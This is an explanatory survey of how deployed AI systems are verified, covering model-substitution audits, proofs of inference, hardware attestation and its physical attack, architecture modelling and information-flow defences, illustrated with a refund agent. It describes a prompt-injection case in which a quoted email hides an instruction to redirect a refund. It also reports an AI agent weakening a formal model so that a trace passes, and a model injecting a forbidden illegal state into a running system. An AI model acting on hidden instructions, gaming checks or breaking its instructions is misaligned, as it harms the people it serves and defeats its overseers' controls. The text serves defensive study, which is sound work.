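Honest hosts also differ from one another, because they choose their own default temperatures, penalise repeated words or add a system prompt, usually without documenting it. A test that compares every host with one reference configuration may therefore wrongly flag honest ones. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by changing the null hypothesis, so that a host counts as honest if at least one configuration in a set C of legitimate ones explains its replies.

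Their auditor runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each reply is to it. For a reply of L tokens, the score is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

with both sums running over the tokens. Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t (minus the logarithm of its probability), and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal that the model itself would expect at that point. A different temperature shifts the scores of all replies together, so the auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores add up to roughly zero. Replies from a substitute tend to remain surprising at any temperature. The auditor counts the replies with z above 3 and flags the host if there are too many. To set the limit, the auditor simulates honest audits under each of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds for each one a count that at most 5% of honest audits exceed, and takes the largest of these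 counts.

On 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. One audit cost less than 16 US cents in fees. But when a host replaced Qwen3.8-27B with one deployment of the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, the test detected the change in longer replies at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the replies came from the older model.

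The result also depends on which configurations the auditor includes in C. When Mei and colleagues removed those with repetition and similar penalties, the test wrongly flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits in one setting. With them included, however, the audit is designed to pass a host that quietly applies a repetition penalty to the refund agent's model. An auditor also needs the claimed model's weights, so the method cannot check a host's claim to be serving a closed model.

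If the host cooperates, the auditor can plant a signal during setup. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the short reasoning summaries that some services show beside the answer. Each model gets a small add-on that nudges its summaries towards a secret set of words, and the auditor counts those words. The check covers only the summary, so a host that writes summaries and answers in separate processes could use the right model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer.

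### Why honest machines disagree

An auditor with the weights could, in principle, rerun a request and compare the results number by number. Rounding makes this difficult, as the temperature-zero experiments by Yuan and colleagues showed, and a single changed token alters everything the model writes after it. The auditor therefore has to tolerate some differences to avoid rejecting honest hosts, which makes it possible for dishonest hosts to change the model or settings somewhat without being caught.

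One remedy is to remove the variation. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that does this by fixing the software, the GPU type and the random seed. In a test with 1,000 prompts on two separate H100 machines, every result matched bit for bit across 10,000 runs. The model's raw token scores still differed by about one part in ten million between an A100 and an H100, so a checker needs the same type of GPU as the host. A host that mixes different hardware would have to reorganise its service to offer this.

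*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) accepts small numerical differences but fixes the randomness. The host and checker share a seed, which determines the random noise added to each token's score before the highest one wins. The checker, which again needs the weights, recomputes the scores and measures how far the score of the host's token falls below that of the checker's own winner. Rounding should change the winner only when two tokens are nearly tied, which leaves a small gap. The wrong seed or a different temperature produces larger gaps, so this method can detect differences in sampling settings that API-TAIL is designed to tolerate.

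### Random checks and cryptographic proofs

A host that wants to keep its model's weights secret can publish a commitment to them, which is a short fingerprint that ties the host to specific weights without revealing them. The host can then prove statements about computations done with those weights.

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, reduce the work by requiring proofs for only a random sample of requests. For every request, the host records the model's choices and sends the user a commitment to this record. The auditor behaves like an ordinary customer, then reveals itself after receiving the reply and demands a proof. The host repeats the computation in high precision, forces it to follow the recorded choices, and proves how much the original and recomputed probabilities differ. Forcing the same choices prevents one changed token from making the two runs diverge.

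For Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of positions when the host ran the promised 16-bit arithmetic. It did so at 1.7% of positions with 8-bit arithmetic and at 11% when the host substituted the 8-billion-parameter version. A single request is still weak evidence about precision. In the worst case, the test recognised only 1.3% of 8-bit requests, although it caught at least 42% of substituted ones. Repetition makes up for this. If a host cheats on a share α of requests and the test recognises a share d of those, the number of audits needed to keep the chance of escape at η is

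N = ln η / ln(1 − αd).

With α = 0.1, d = 0.01 and η = 0.05, this gives about 3,000 audits, a tiny fraction of a large service's traffic.

Recording the choices reduced the host's throughput by 1% or less. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original reply. Guo and colleagues' prototype used an Intel enclave to produce the proofs, although they advertise the method as needing no trusted hardware. These figures therefore don't measure the overhead of a cryptographic proof. They extrapolated their false-alarm rate of at most one in 100,000 requests from a few thousand honest requests.

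The argument for checking only a sample of requests is that a host must cheat often to save money. That argument does not apply to an intruder who alters one reply in a million. For the refund agent, a single manipulated reply might cause a loss, and protecting against that requires checking every request.

Cryptographic proofs can show which model and settings are running, and the time needed to generate them has fallen quickly. Xia, Xu and Wang's *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that the older system zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens of the larger Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the tokens with the same software and costs 6.4 cents per request.

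Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presents FlashProve, a system meant to let users detect when a routing service swaps models or an attacker tampers with replies. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that a proof costs 70 to 95 times as much as the inference. The table uses Solberg's account of FlashProve. The systems ran on different GPUs, so their speeds are only roughly comparable.

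| System | Model | Tokens per second, one GPU | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | One pass over the input |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | The whole reply, including sampling and the point where it stops |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, about 400 billion parameters, 16 billion active per token | 111 | By default, one output token after a window of 1,024 |

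FlashProve's speed is calculated from every token in the window, although the default proof checks only one output token. Its proofs hide the model's weights, while Sable's do not. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak a closed model completely, and recommends Sable for open models. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

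A proof needs an exact statement, so numerical differences matter here too. Sable replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and its proof is about that version. On a standard text, the whole-number version and the 16-bit model had the same most probable next token at 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, scores on a knowledge test and a mathematics test stayed within 1.7 points of the original. The host must serve the whole-number version, and anyone who relies on safety tests of the 16-bit model has to repeat them on that version.

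*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the replacement by allowing each operation a bounded rounding error, so the host can keep its normal arithmetic, batching and random sampling. In calibration runs with five models, the bounds rejected none of about 3.8 million honest steps. Proofs can take much less computation if the checker examines fewer values. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) opens only the values along a path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for a zkLLM proof of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

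Even a perfect proof of inference covers only the step from input tokens to output tokens. It can show that the committed model produced a request for a 150-euro refund, but not whether the scaffold then ran the limit check.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

Attestation can cover both the model and ordinary programs such as the limit check. It relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, in which the processor isolates a program from the rest of the machine and encrypts its memory. Guo and colleagues put the slowdown on NVIDIA's H100 at about 20%, far less than a proof would cause. They note that only certain NVIDIA chips support this, so a host that uses Google's or Amazon's processors would need costly changes.

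When the protected environment starts, each stage computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the next stage before running it. The processor combines these hashes in a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The final value, called the measurement, changes if anyone alters a component or the order in which they load. To check the machine, a client sends a fresh random number. The processor signs the measurement together with that number and, in a careful design, a fingerprint of the key that will encrypt the session. The random number prevents the host from replaying an old statement. The fingerprint ties the statement to the machine at the other end of the connection. The signing key belongs to the individual chip, and the manufacturer, for example Intel or AMD, certifies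 it. NVIDIA's GPUs sign a separate statement about their firmware and security mode, which does not identify the model in their memory.

The client must also know which measurement to expect. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a service announced in June 2024 for AI requests too large for a phone or laptop, uses a public log for this. Apple adds the measurement of every production build to the log and cannot rewrite earlier entries. Users' devices send data only to servers whose measurement is in the log, so a server running secret software would fail the check. Apple promised to publish each build's software image within 90 days, has released the source code of some security-critical parts, and provides tools for running the images on a Mac. But a device may trust a new build before any outsider has examined it. Apple also designs the chips, certifies their keys, writes the software and runs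 the servers, so users still have to trust Apple about the hardware.

Physical attacks are a serious weakness of attestation. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations and could then forge attestations for software that was not running in an enclave. They also used the forgeries to get around NVIDIA's GPU protection. Intel and AMD do not include such physical attacks among the threats their products are meant to stop. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which is hard for an outsider to get but easy for the host. At present, attestation therefore protects better against remote intruders and careless operators than against a host determined to cheat.

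A valid attestation also doesn't show that the software works well. If the servers running vLLM 0.11.0 had been able to attest, they would have correctly identified their software, even though it lost most of Kimi K2's tool calls. In August 2025, each of Anthropic's servers could have attested correctly while the router sent requests to the wrong servers.

The measurement usually leaves out many settings because it covers what loads at the start, typically the firmware, operating system and serving software. Model weights and configuration files are included only if a measured program hashes them too. The system prompt, temperature and tool list often arrive with each request, the agent's memory and document collections change from day to day, and the payment service runs on someone else's machines. If the refund agent reads its 200-euro limit from a database, an employee can raise the limit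 to 2,000 without affecting the measurement. The shop can prevent this by building the limit into the measured software, but then it must publish a new expected measurement with every legitimate change to the limit.

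## How is a deployed system described so that it can be analysed?

An architecture description shows how the parts of a deployed system work together, which an analyst can't learn just from knowing which software is running. It is a model of the system's components, their connections, and the data and permissions that pass between them. To find out whether the refund agent could pay 300 euros without approval, the analyst uses the description to check which parts can reach the payment service, what they can send it and who can change the limit.

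### The refund agent's connections

The simplest architecture description is a graph. *Discovering the Relation Between Architectural Models and Reference Architectures* (2026) defines an architecture model as a pair M = (C, E), where C is the set of components and E ⊆ C × C is the set of connections between them. Each component has a type that defines its visible interface.

The graph alone does not contain enough information to answer most questions about safety. For each connection, an analyst also needs to know what data it carries, what permission governs it and which settings can change it. The description should also mark trust boundaries, the places where data pass between parts that different people control or that deserve different levels of trust.

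| Connection | Data | Trust boundary | Permission | Settings that alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer → email tool | Free text | Public to shop | Anyone may write | Spam rules |
| Scaffold → model | Instructions, email, notes, tool results | Shop to model host | Scaffold only | Template, system prompt, model version |
| Model → parser | Proposed tool call | Unpredictable text to ordinary code | Model may propose any call | Tool list, parser version |
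| Parser → limit check | Order number, amount | None | Refund calls only | Limit of 200 euros |
| Order database → limit check | Total already refunded | None | Read only | Database address |
| Staff → limit check | Approval of one payment | Staff login | Named approvers only | List of approvers |
| Limit check → refund tool → payment service | Order number, amount | Shop to outside company | Only the refund tool holds the payment key | Key, test or live address |
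| Scaffold → reply filter → customer | Reply | Shop to public | Only the address on the order | Filter rules |

It matters where the payment key is held because the sandbox allows the scaffold to contact the payment service. If the scaffold also held the key, it could pay without going through the limit check. A false note could also let a payment through if the check took the refund total from the agent's notes on the customer, which the model writes. A plain list of parts would not show where the key is held or where the total comes from.

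### Architecture languages

Software can only analyse a description written in a language with fixed meanings. The Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL) is one such language, intended for real-time and safety-critical systems. Its components include processes, threads and devices. An AADL component type defines what is visible from outside, and an implementation defines the internals. *Formalization of the AADL Run-Time Services with Time* (2025) explains that one general model can cover a family of products, and that a tool uses it to generate an instance model of one product. For the refund agent, the general model would cover all the permitted configurations, and the instance model would describe the one in use. The standard, SAE International's *AS5506 Architecture Analysis & Design Language (AADL)*, also has operational modes for describing changes at runtime. For example,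 the refund agent's model could include a mode in which the shop has suspended refunds.

Analysts use AADL models to predict timing, security and availability, and an annex to the language covers faults and hazards, according to *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021). The AGREE tool adds assume-guarantee contracts and checks whether the components' contracts together imply the system's requirements. AGREE assumes that the lowest-level components meet their contracts, as *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) points out, so someone has to verify this by other means.

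SysML v2 is a more general language for systems engineering. *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (2026) describes its formal core and the textual notation it offers alongside diagrams. A requirement in SysML v2 is a kind of constraint, so the shop could attach a logical formula to the sentence about approvals. The language's formal semantics also let tools translate a model for contract checking or for reachability analysis, which determines whether the system can ever get into a given state. HAMR's *AADL Concepts in SysMLv2* documents libraries that express AADL's components, ports and connections in SysML v2.

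Even a simple type check on connections can find faults, such as when vLLM passed a list to Kimi K2's chat template instead of a string. vLLM also dropped an argument, which would have been harder to find because Kimi's code did not declare it by name.

These languages represent a learned component as a box with an interface and, if possible, a contract. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed such contracts for neural networks. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) applies AADL and AGREE to a system that learns from a pilot's responses when its sensors disagree. The model leaves out how the learning algorithm works, but the analysis still showed that the system would violate two requirements if the pilot failed to respond. *RAD-AI* (2026) adds labels for machine-learning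 models, monitors and human decisions to ordinary software diagrams, and divides the system into deterministic and non-deterministic regions.

For the refund agent's model, the only contract that an analyst can rely on is very weak: it returns some sequence of tokens.

### Component inventories

Many organisations already keep a simpler kind of description, a machine-readable inventory of the software they use. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) names SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, as widely adopted formats. A company can use such an inventory to quickly find every system that runs a faulty release, such as vLLM 0.11.0.

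Both formats can now describe AI components. SPDX 3.0 introduced profiles for AI and datasets. In *AIGen*, Pepe and D'Amici (2026) present a tool that fills in the AI profile. They say that datasets, model weights, training pipelines and runtime dependencies need documenting, and that practical tools for this are scarce. For CycloneDX, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) uses an OWASP generator that takes the name of a model on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and collects its metadata, licences, documentation and external references from the public repository.

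An inventory produced in this way cannot contain the shop's system prompt, its refund limit or its host's routing rules, because none of them are in the model's repository. Recording permissions is a more general problem. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds CycloneDX fields for a tool's name and version but none for its permissions, and *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) argues that existing inventories have little or no room for what an agent is allowed to do. As a workaround, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) defines a CycloneDX-compatible inventory of agent skills (add-on packages of abilities) that records each skill's declared permissions. A skill could still exceed the permissions its author declared unless something enforces them.

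### Configuration as typed code

A team can keep prompts, limits and routing rules as text files under version control, so that every change has an author, a date and a line-by-line comparison with the previous version. It can also give each setting a type and a permitted range, and have a program check the files before the system loads them. *Engineering as Code* (2026) does this for physical engineering designs, with checks that take milliseconds. In the refund agent's file, the limit could be a whole number of cents between 0 and 20,000. An employee who typed 200,000 would then get an error message, and any change to the permitted range would appear in the version history.

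Rules are more useful when they relate several settings to one another. *Assistants, Not Architects* (Sahu, Bothra and colleagues, 2026) presents Kepler, a system that describes data-centre hardware and software as typed Python objects. Experts add rules about what each component requires and is incompatible with. A solver then looks for a design that satisfies all the rules. If there is none, it reports a small set of conflicting rules. Kepler deliberately leaves out how each component works internally, so it can detect incompatible combinations but not bugs.

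Typed configuration can also prevent some contradictions. If a single setting, "test" or "live", determined both the payment service's address and the sentence about it in the system prompt, the agent could not be told that it was in a test while it paid out real money. But a correct configuration file does not help if the software ignores it, as happened on Azure.

### Checking the description against traces

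To find such differences, engineers add logging to the running system, record traces and check whether the description allows each trace. This is called conformance checking.

Let R be the set of all runs the real system could produce, B the set of runs the description allows, and S the set of runs that meet a safety requirement. If R ⊆ B and B ⊆ S, then R ⊆ S, so the real system meets the requirement. For a small description, a program can often check B ⊆ S completely. To check R ⊆ B, engineers usually have only a sample of recorded traces, which can prove the description wrong if one falls outside B but cannot prove that every future run will fall inside it. If the shop's log contained a payment with no limit check before it, perhaps because staff can also issue refunds from a web page, the description would be missing a connection.

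A description that allowed any behaviour would pass every trace check, so engineers also need to check it against the requirements. For example, an AI agent repaired a formal model of Kudu-Raft, a component that keeps copies of a database consistent. To make a recorded trace fit, the agent changed the model so that one server could overwrite another's log unconditionally. The trace then passed, but a check against the safety requirements showed that the repaired model also allowed a late message to delete data the servers had already agreed on.

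### Can AI models write the description?

Experts can take months to write a detailed formal model of a real system. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could do it for eleven systems, from a simple lock in an operating system to databases that run on several servers. The AI models receive the source code and write a description in TLA+, a language that represents a system as variables and actions that change them.

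The benchmark scores a description on its syntax, whether it runs without errors, whether it conforms to traces of the real system, and whether it satisfies requirements that experts wrote. In the original version, the conformance score was n_c / n_t, where n_t is the number of actions in the logged code and n_c is the number the description reproduced without error. The benchmark now splits traces into single steps, each with an action and the states before and after it, so that an engineer can see which action is wrong.

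*Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+*, which the benchmark's developers published with SIGOPS in May 2026, reports results for eleven newer models. Syntax scores were close to perfect, but conformance averaged about 46%, and the models' descriptions satisfied about 41% of the requirements. The models often described the textbook version of a protocol. For example, servers running the coordination program ZooKeeper elect a leader by voting, and each keeps only the latest vote from every other server. Claude Sonnet's description also kept the old votes, so it allowed states that the real program cannot reach.

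Within months, an AI agent that can run tools and correct its own work produced much better results. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes this agent, which writes a TLA+ model, adds logging to the code, compares the model with traces and repairs the model until the two agree. The paper evaluates the agent on five systems outside the original eleven, using the benchmark's scoring.

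| Test | AI models | Conformance score |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark, the database Etcd | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 | At best 15%; only Sonnet 4 got as far as this check |
| May 2026, eleven systems | Eleven newer models | About 46% on average |
| Coding agent, five other systems | Claude Opus 4.8 | 70%, or 75% with TLA+ tools |
| Specula, the same five systems | Opus 4.8; Sonnet 4.6; Haiku 4.5 | 100%; 90%; 51% |

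Many of the same researchers built the benchmark and Specula, and they also wrote the requirements for the five systems. A perfect score covers only the behaviour in the recorded traces. Even so, the gap between 70% and 100% with the same AI model suggests that feedback from the running code makes a large difference.

In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, Dubray (2026) had Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 each write a description of the lock in JavaScript. Fable 5 is the newest model in any of these studies. All four descriptions passed every check except conformance, where Opus 4.8's reproduced 89% of the recorded steps, Fable 5's and Sonnet 4.6's 50% each, and Haiku 4.5's 21%. A description in which nothing ever changed would also have scored 21%, because some recorded steps, such as a failed attempt to take the lock, don't change the state.

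Fable 5's description never released the lock during the replay. This was partly an artifact of the test, because the release worked when the description ran from its normal starting state. When Dubray asked for a simpler format, all 40 descriptions of the lock and of a small lock server passed every check. None of 20 first attempts to describe Etcd's much more complicated code passed them all.

Sahu and colleagues report a failure rate of 43% in a different task. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe the requirements and constraints of 11 programs for running cloud services, with references for each statement, and compared the answers with an expert's. Their table lists 45 statements, of which 20 were wrong, 11 matched the expert's and 14 were correct additions. The model also missed 22 properties that the expert included. One wrong statement was that Linkerd and Docker cannot be used together,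 which the model based on an obscure conflict between two particular versions. For five pieces of hardware, whose properties are in published data sheets, its answers were completely accurate.

This was a small test of one AI model, and no results for newer models appear to be public. Gemini worked from documentation and online sources, while Specula can compare its descriptions with the code and with traces. The 43% figure is therefore a good reason to distrust an unchecked description, but it doesn't reliably show how well an agent with access to the running system would do.

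### Is the effort worth it?

The main reason to write a description is that a program can check a small model exhaustively. Suppose two copies of the refund agent handle two emails about the same order, and each wants to refund 150 euros. Each copy reads the total already refunded before it pays. If both read a total of zero before either has paid, the shop pays 300 euros without approval. The two reads and two payments can happen in six orders, four of which lead to this result. A model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, would find the problem immediately. An ordinary test would probably miss it because the gap between reading and paying may last only milliseconds.

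Specula has found many faults of this kind. In 48 conventional systems it found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. The researchers have reported 89 of them to developers, who have confirmed 68 so far. One was a deadlock that had been in GCC's library for parallel programs for at least five years. Model checking revealed 200 of the bugs. For 187 of these, the search was one that finds the shortest path to a failure, and half of those paths had nine steps or fewer. None of the 48 systems is an AI agent, but a scaffold with queues, retries and several workers has much in common with them.

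Critics object that descriptions go out of date and omit what matters. *Models as Governed Interfaces for AI-Native MBSE* (Gower, 2026) examined a public SysML v2 reconstruction of Apollo 11. The reconstruction's structure was complete, but it lacked the derivations, sources and evidence behind its contents. The refund agent's table has the same weakness, because it gives the limit as 200 euros but does not record who chose that figure or whether anyone tested the system with it.

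Extracting a system's description from its code helps keep the description up to date. According to *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026), the ROSDiscover tool recovers the architecture of robot software from its code and detects misconfigurations, and similar tools extract the workflow graphs of AI agents. A full Specula run takes a median of 3.7 hours and costs 57 dollars in model usage, so a team could repeat it after each major change.

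The extracted description still needs checking. Specula had to repair its models of all 48 systems. Of the apparent violations it tried to reproduce in the real code, 47.5% were real bugs and 48.8% were not, usually because the model or the requirement was wrong. The weaker Sonnet 4.6 sometimes produced a false bug by injecting an illegal state into the running system, which its instructions forbade. Traces can also miss whole functions. In one SysMoBench run, the traces contained no use of one of the lock operations, so the benchmark could not check that part of the description.

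Code is also the wrong source for some questions. If a programmer forgot the limit check, an accurate description of the code would leave it out too, and only a separately written requirement would show that the check was missing. Extraction cannot recover settings stored outside the code, such as a refund limit in a database. The shop has to read such values from the live system and compare them with the description whenever they change.

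## What can be proved from the architecture when the model is unpredictable?

An analyst can prove some properties of the refund agent without knowing anything about its model. The analyst assumes that the model may return any text at every step, and shows that the surrounding software still prevents a particular bad outcome. The proof then covers every run the system can produce, whichever model the shop installs.

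The result still holds if the shop changes the model, the temperature or the system prompt. It also holds under prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or a web page and the model follows them.

Such a proof can show which actions the system can take, in what order and with what data, but not whether an answer is true or a decision is wise. For example, an agent that refused every refund would satisfy the approval requirement.

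The proof assumes that the model can act only through the connections in the architecture description. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives a way to prove this for an agent that runs alongside a protected routine. It separates the protected part of the system's state from the agent's own, then shows that no single step by the agent changes the protected part or adds to the ways it can later change, so no sequence of steps can either. For the refund agent, the protected part would include the payment key, the list of approvals and the total already refunded.

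### Checking the order of actions

To check the order of actions, the analyst first draws the agent's workflow as a graph of steps. In the table, a small refund is one that the limit check allows without approval, and a large refund is one that needs it. The letters a and p mark the two events that the requirement concerns.

| Step | Possible next steps | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Read email | Model | |
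| Model | Look up order, Limit check, Send reply | |
| Look up order | Model | |
| Limit check | Small refund, Staff decision | |
| Small refund | Model, Small refund (retry) | |
| Staff decision | Approval, Model | |
| Approval | Large refund | a |
| Large refund | Model, Large refund (retry) | p |
| Send reply | None | |

After the model's step, the graph allows every action that the model can request, because the analyst assumes nothing about its choice.

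The analyst then writes the requirement in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. The version for finite traces suits an agent that finishes each email. "Every large refund needs its own approval beforehand" becomes

(¬p W a) ∧ G(p → N(¬p W a)).

Here ¬p W a means that no large refund happens until staff approve one, and none happens if they never do. G means "at every step", and N means "at the next step, if there is one". The first half of the formula covers the first large refund, and the second half restarts this requirement after each large refund.

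A program can turn the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads events one by one and changes its state accordingly. Events other than a and p leave the state unchanged.

| State | After a | After p |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | Approved | Violated |
| Approved | Approved | No approval |
| Violated | Violated | Violated |

Finally, the program forms the product of the graph and the automaton by pairing each step with each state. Nine steps and three states give at most 27 pairs. The program starts from "Read email" with the state "No approval", follows every arrow, updates the state and looks for a pair that contains "Violated". The shortest path to one is

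Read email → Model → Limit check → Staff decision → Approval → Large refund → Large refund.

The first payment uses up the approval, and when its confirmation is lost, the retry pays again without one. One remedy is to give both attempts the same reference number, so that the payment service pays only once, and to count them as one payment. Without the retry arrow on the large refund, the search reaches only nine pairs and none is a violation, which proves that every run the graph allows meets the requirement.

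The proof depends on correct labels. The table does not label a retried small refund with p, yet a 150-euro refund sent twice pays out 300 euros without approval. The formula also accepts any approval for the next large refund, even if staff approved a smaller amount. The limit check therefore has to compare the refund with the approved amount, and the analyst has to verify in its code that it does.

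### Agentproof

Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, automate this kind of analysis. Their program extracts a graph from workflows written in four frameworks for building agents: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. LangGraph declares its steps and connections explicitly. In the others, the program has to work out the graph from a list of tasks, an order of speakers or a set of nested agents. It then runs six structural checks:

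1. The workflow can reach every exit from the start.
2. Every step that the workflow can reach can still lead to an exit.
3. Every step except an exit has a next step.
4. All connections out of a routing step are conditional.
5. The workflow contains a human step. A stricter version requires one on every path to a sensitive tool.
6. Every tool step declares its tools.

Xavier and colleagues ran the checks on 18 workflows, each with between 5 and 12 steps. Five had a structural fault, such as an email assistant whose drafts never reached the sending step. Ten had no human step, although at least one of these was low-risk and arguably did not need one. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and included typical faults on purpose, so the results show that the program can detect such faults but not how common they are. The automaton method also found a missing review step that ten random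 runs of the same workflow had not revealed. On an artificial graph of 5,000 steps, the structural checks took about 105 milliseconds.

Agentproof's language for ordering rules cannot express "no refund until approval", because its "until" rules cannot contain "not". A user has to rely instead on the stricter human check, which removes all human steps from the graph and tests whether the sensitive tool is still reachable. The refund agent would pass this check even with the faulty retry, because every path to a large refund includes at least one staff decision.

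The paper's example rule "Deploy approval", `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, has the order backwards because it requires an approval after the deployment. As the paper defines the automaton, a violation occurs only if a second deployment happens before any approval, so a single unapproved deployment would pass.

The extraction can also go wrong. In LangGraph workflows, Agentproof recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would miss a human step called `manager_approval` and raise a false alarm. It would also count a model step called `humanize_reply` as a person, which is more dangerous because a workflow with no human step could then pass the check. Agentproof also raises false alarms because it ignores the conditions at routing steps and treats every branch as possible.

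Some frameworks let a running agent add steps or other agents to its workflow. A proof about the original workflow graph does not cover the changed one, so the operator must either forbid such changes or repeat the checks after each change. Many agents have no fixed workflow, only a loop in which the model may call any tool at any time. Their graph allows every order of tool calls, so only ordinary code, such as the limit check, can exclude the dangerous orders.

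### Lean4Agent and the cooperative model

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that each model step can do its job. It describes workflows in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that checks proofs mechanically. Each step has preconditions, which must hold before it runs, and postconditions, which should hold afterwards. The paper assumes that if the preconditions hold, the model can produce a result that satisfies the postconditions. Lean then checks whether the earlier steps supply everything the later ones need.

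This method finds faults that are easy to overlook. In one programming workflow, a step meant to verify a repair needed evidence from earlier steps but ran without the conversation history. For the refund agent, the same method could show that the step that writes the reply never receives the staff's decision. A further layer uses Lean, ordinary programs and a language model as judge to examine recorded runs and find the step that broke its contract.

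Wang and colleagues compared three workflows that passed the check with three that failed it on each benchmark. Averaged over five models, the passing workflows solved 58.3% of 50 hard programming problems, and the failing ones solved 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. With so few workflows in each group, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the difference. A language model wrote the conditions for each step. The researchers found mistakes in 36 of 1,460 conditions, but correcting them changed none of the check's results.

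The method can make a workflow more reliable, but it cannot protect the approval requirement against a malicious email. The proof assumes that the model does its job, which is no longer true once the model follows instructions hidden in the email.

### Labels on data

A refund can follow a valid approval and still go to the wrong account. To rule this out, the analyst has to track data as well as actions. Information-flow control tracks data by attaching labels to it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) places the use of this technique for AI agents in a line of security research dating back to the 1970s.

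Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a design from Microsoft. An integrity label records who may have influenced a piece of data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data x and y, it combines their labels as follows:

writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

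If one order belongs to Anna and another to Ben, only the shop may read a text based on both orders, so the agent may not send it to either customer. The simplest integrity labels have two values, trusted and untrusted, and anything that depends on untrusted data becomes untrusted.

FIDES gives everything the model writes the combined label of the whole input, without working out which parts of the input the model used. Ordinary code then applies two rules before each tool call. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may depend only on trusted data, and the agent may send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

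Applied directly, these rules would stop the refund agent from issuing any refunds, because everything the model writes after reading a customer's email is untrusted. FIDES and another design, CaMeL by Debenedetti and colleagues, avoid this by dividing the work between two models, a pattern Willison proposed. A planning model chooses the actions and normally does not see untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

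In CaMeL, the planning model writes a Python program based only on the trusted request and descriptions of the tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the labels and checks the policies at each tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states that untrusted data can influence which branch of the program runs but cannot add a new one.

FIDES lets the planning model choose one action at a time. It stores untrusted results in named variables, which the planning model can pass to other tools without reading their contents. The planning model may also read an answer from the quarantined model if that answer is restricted to yes or no, because one bit cannot contain hidden instructions. Costa and colleagues describe this option but did not use it in their tests.

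### Why the email cannot change the payee

Suppose the refund tool takes an account number, as it might for customers who paid by bank transfer. Anna writes that her lamp arrived broken. Her email quotes a message from a fake delivery company, and that message contains a hidden instruction to send the refund to a different account.

| Value | Source | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address | Mail server, after authentication | Trusted |
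| Text of the email | Anna and anyone she quotes | Untrusted |
| Account on the order | Order database, searched by sender's address | Trusted |
| Is the complaint justified? | Quarantined model, yes or no | Untrusted, one bit |

If the answer is yes, the plan requests a refund to the account on the order. The hidden instruction may cause the quarantined model to answer wrongly, but that model can only answer yes or no. If the fraudster's account number reached the payee field by some other route, the check in front of the refund tool would block the call because the number would be labelled untrusted. The wording of the instruction cannot affect this check, which uses the label, not the text.

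If the plan looked up the order using an order number from the email's text, the account it found would depend on untrusted data and so become untrusted. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate senders' addresses, so the plan can search by address instead.

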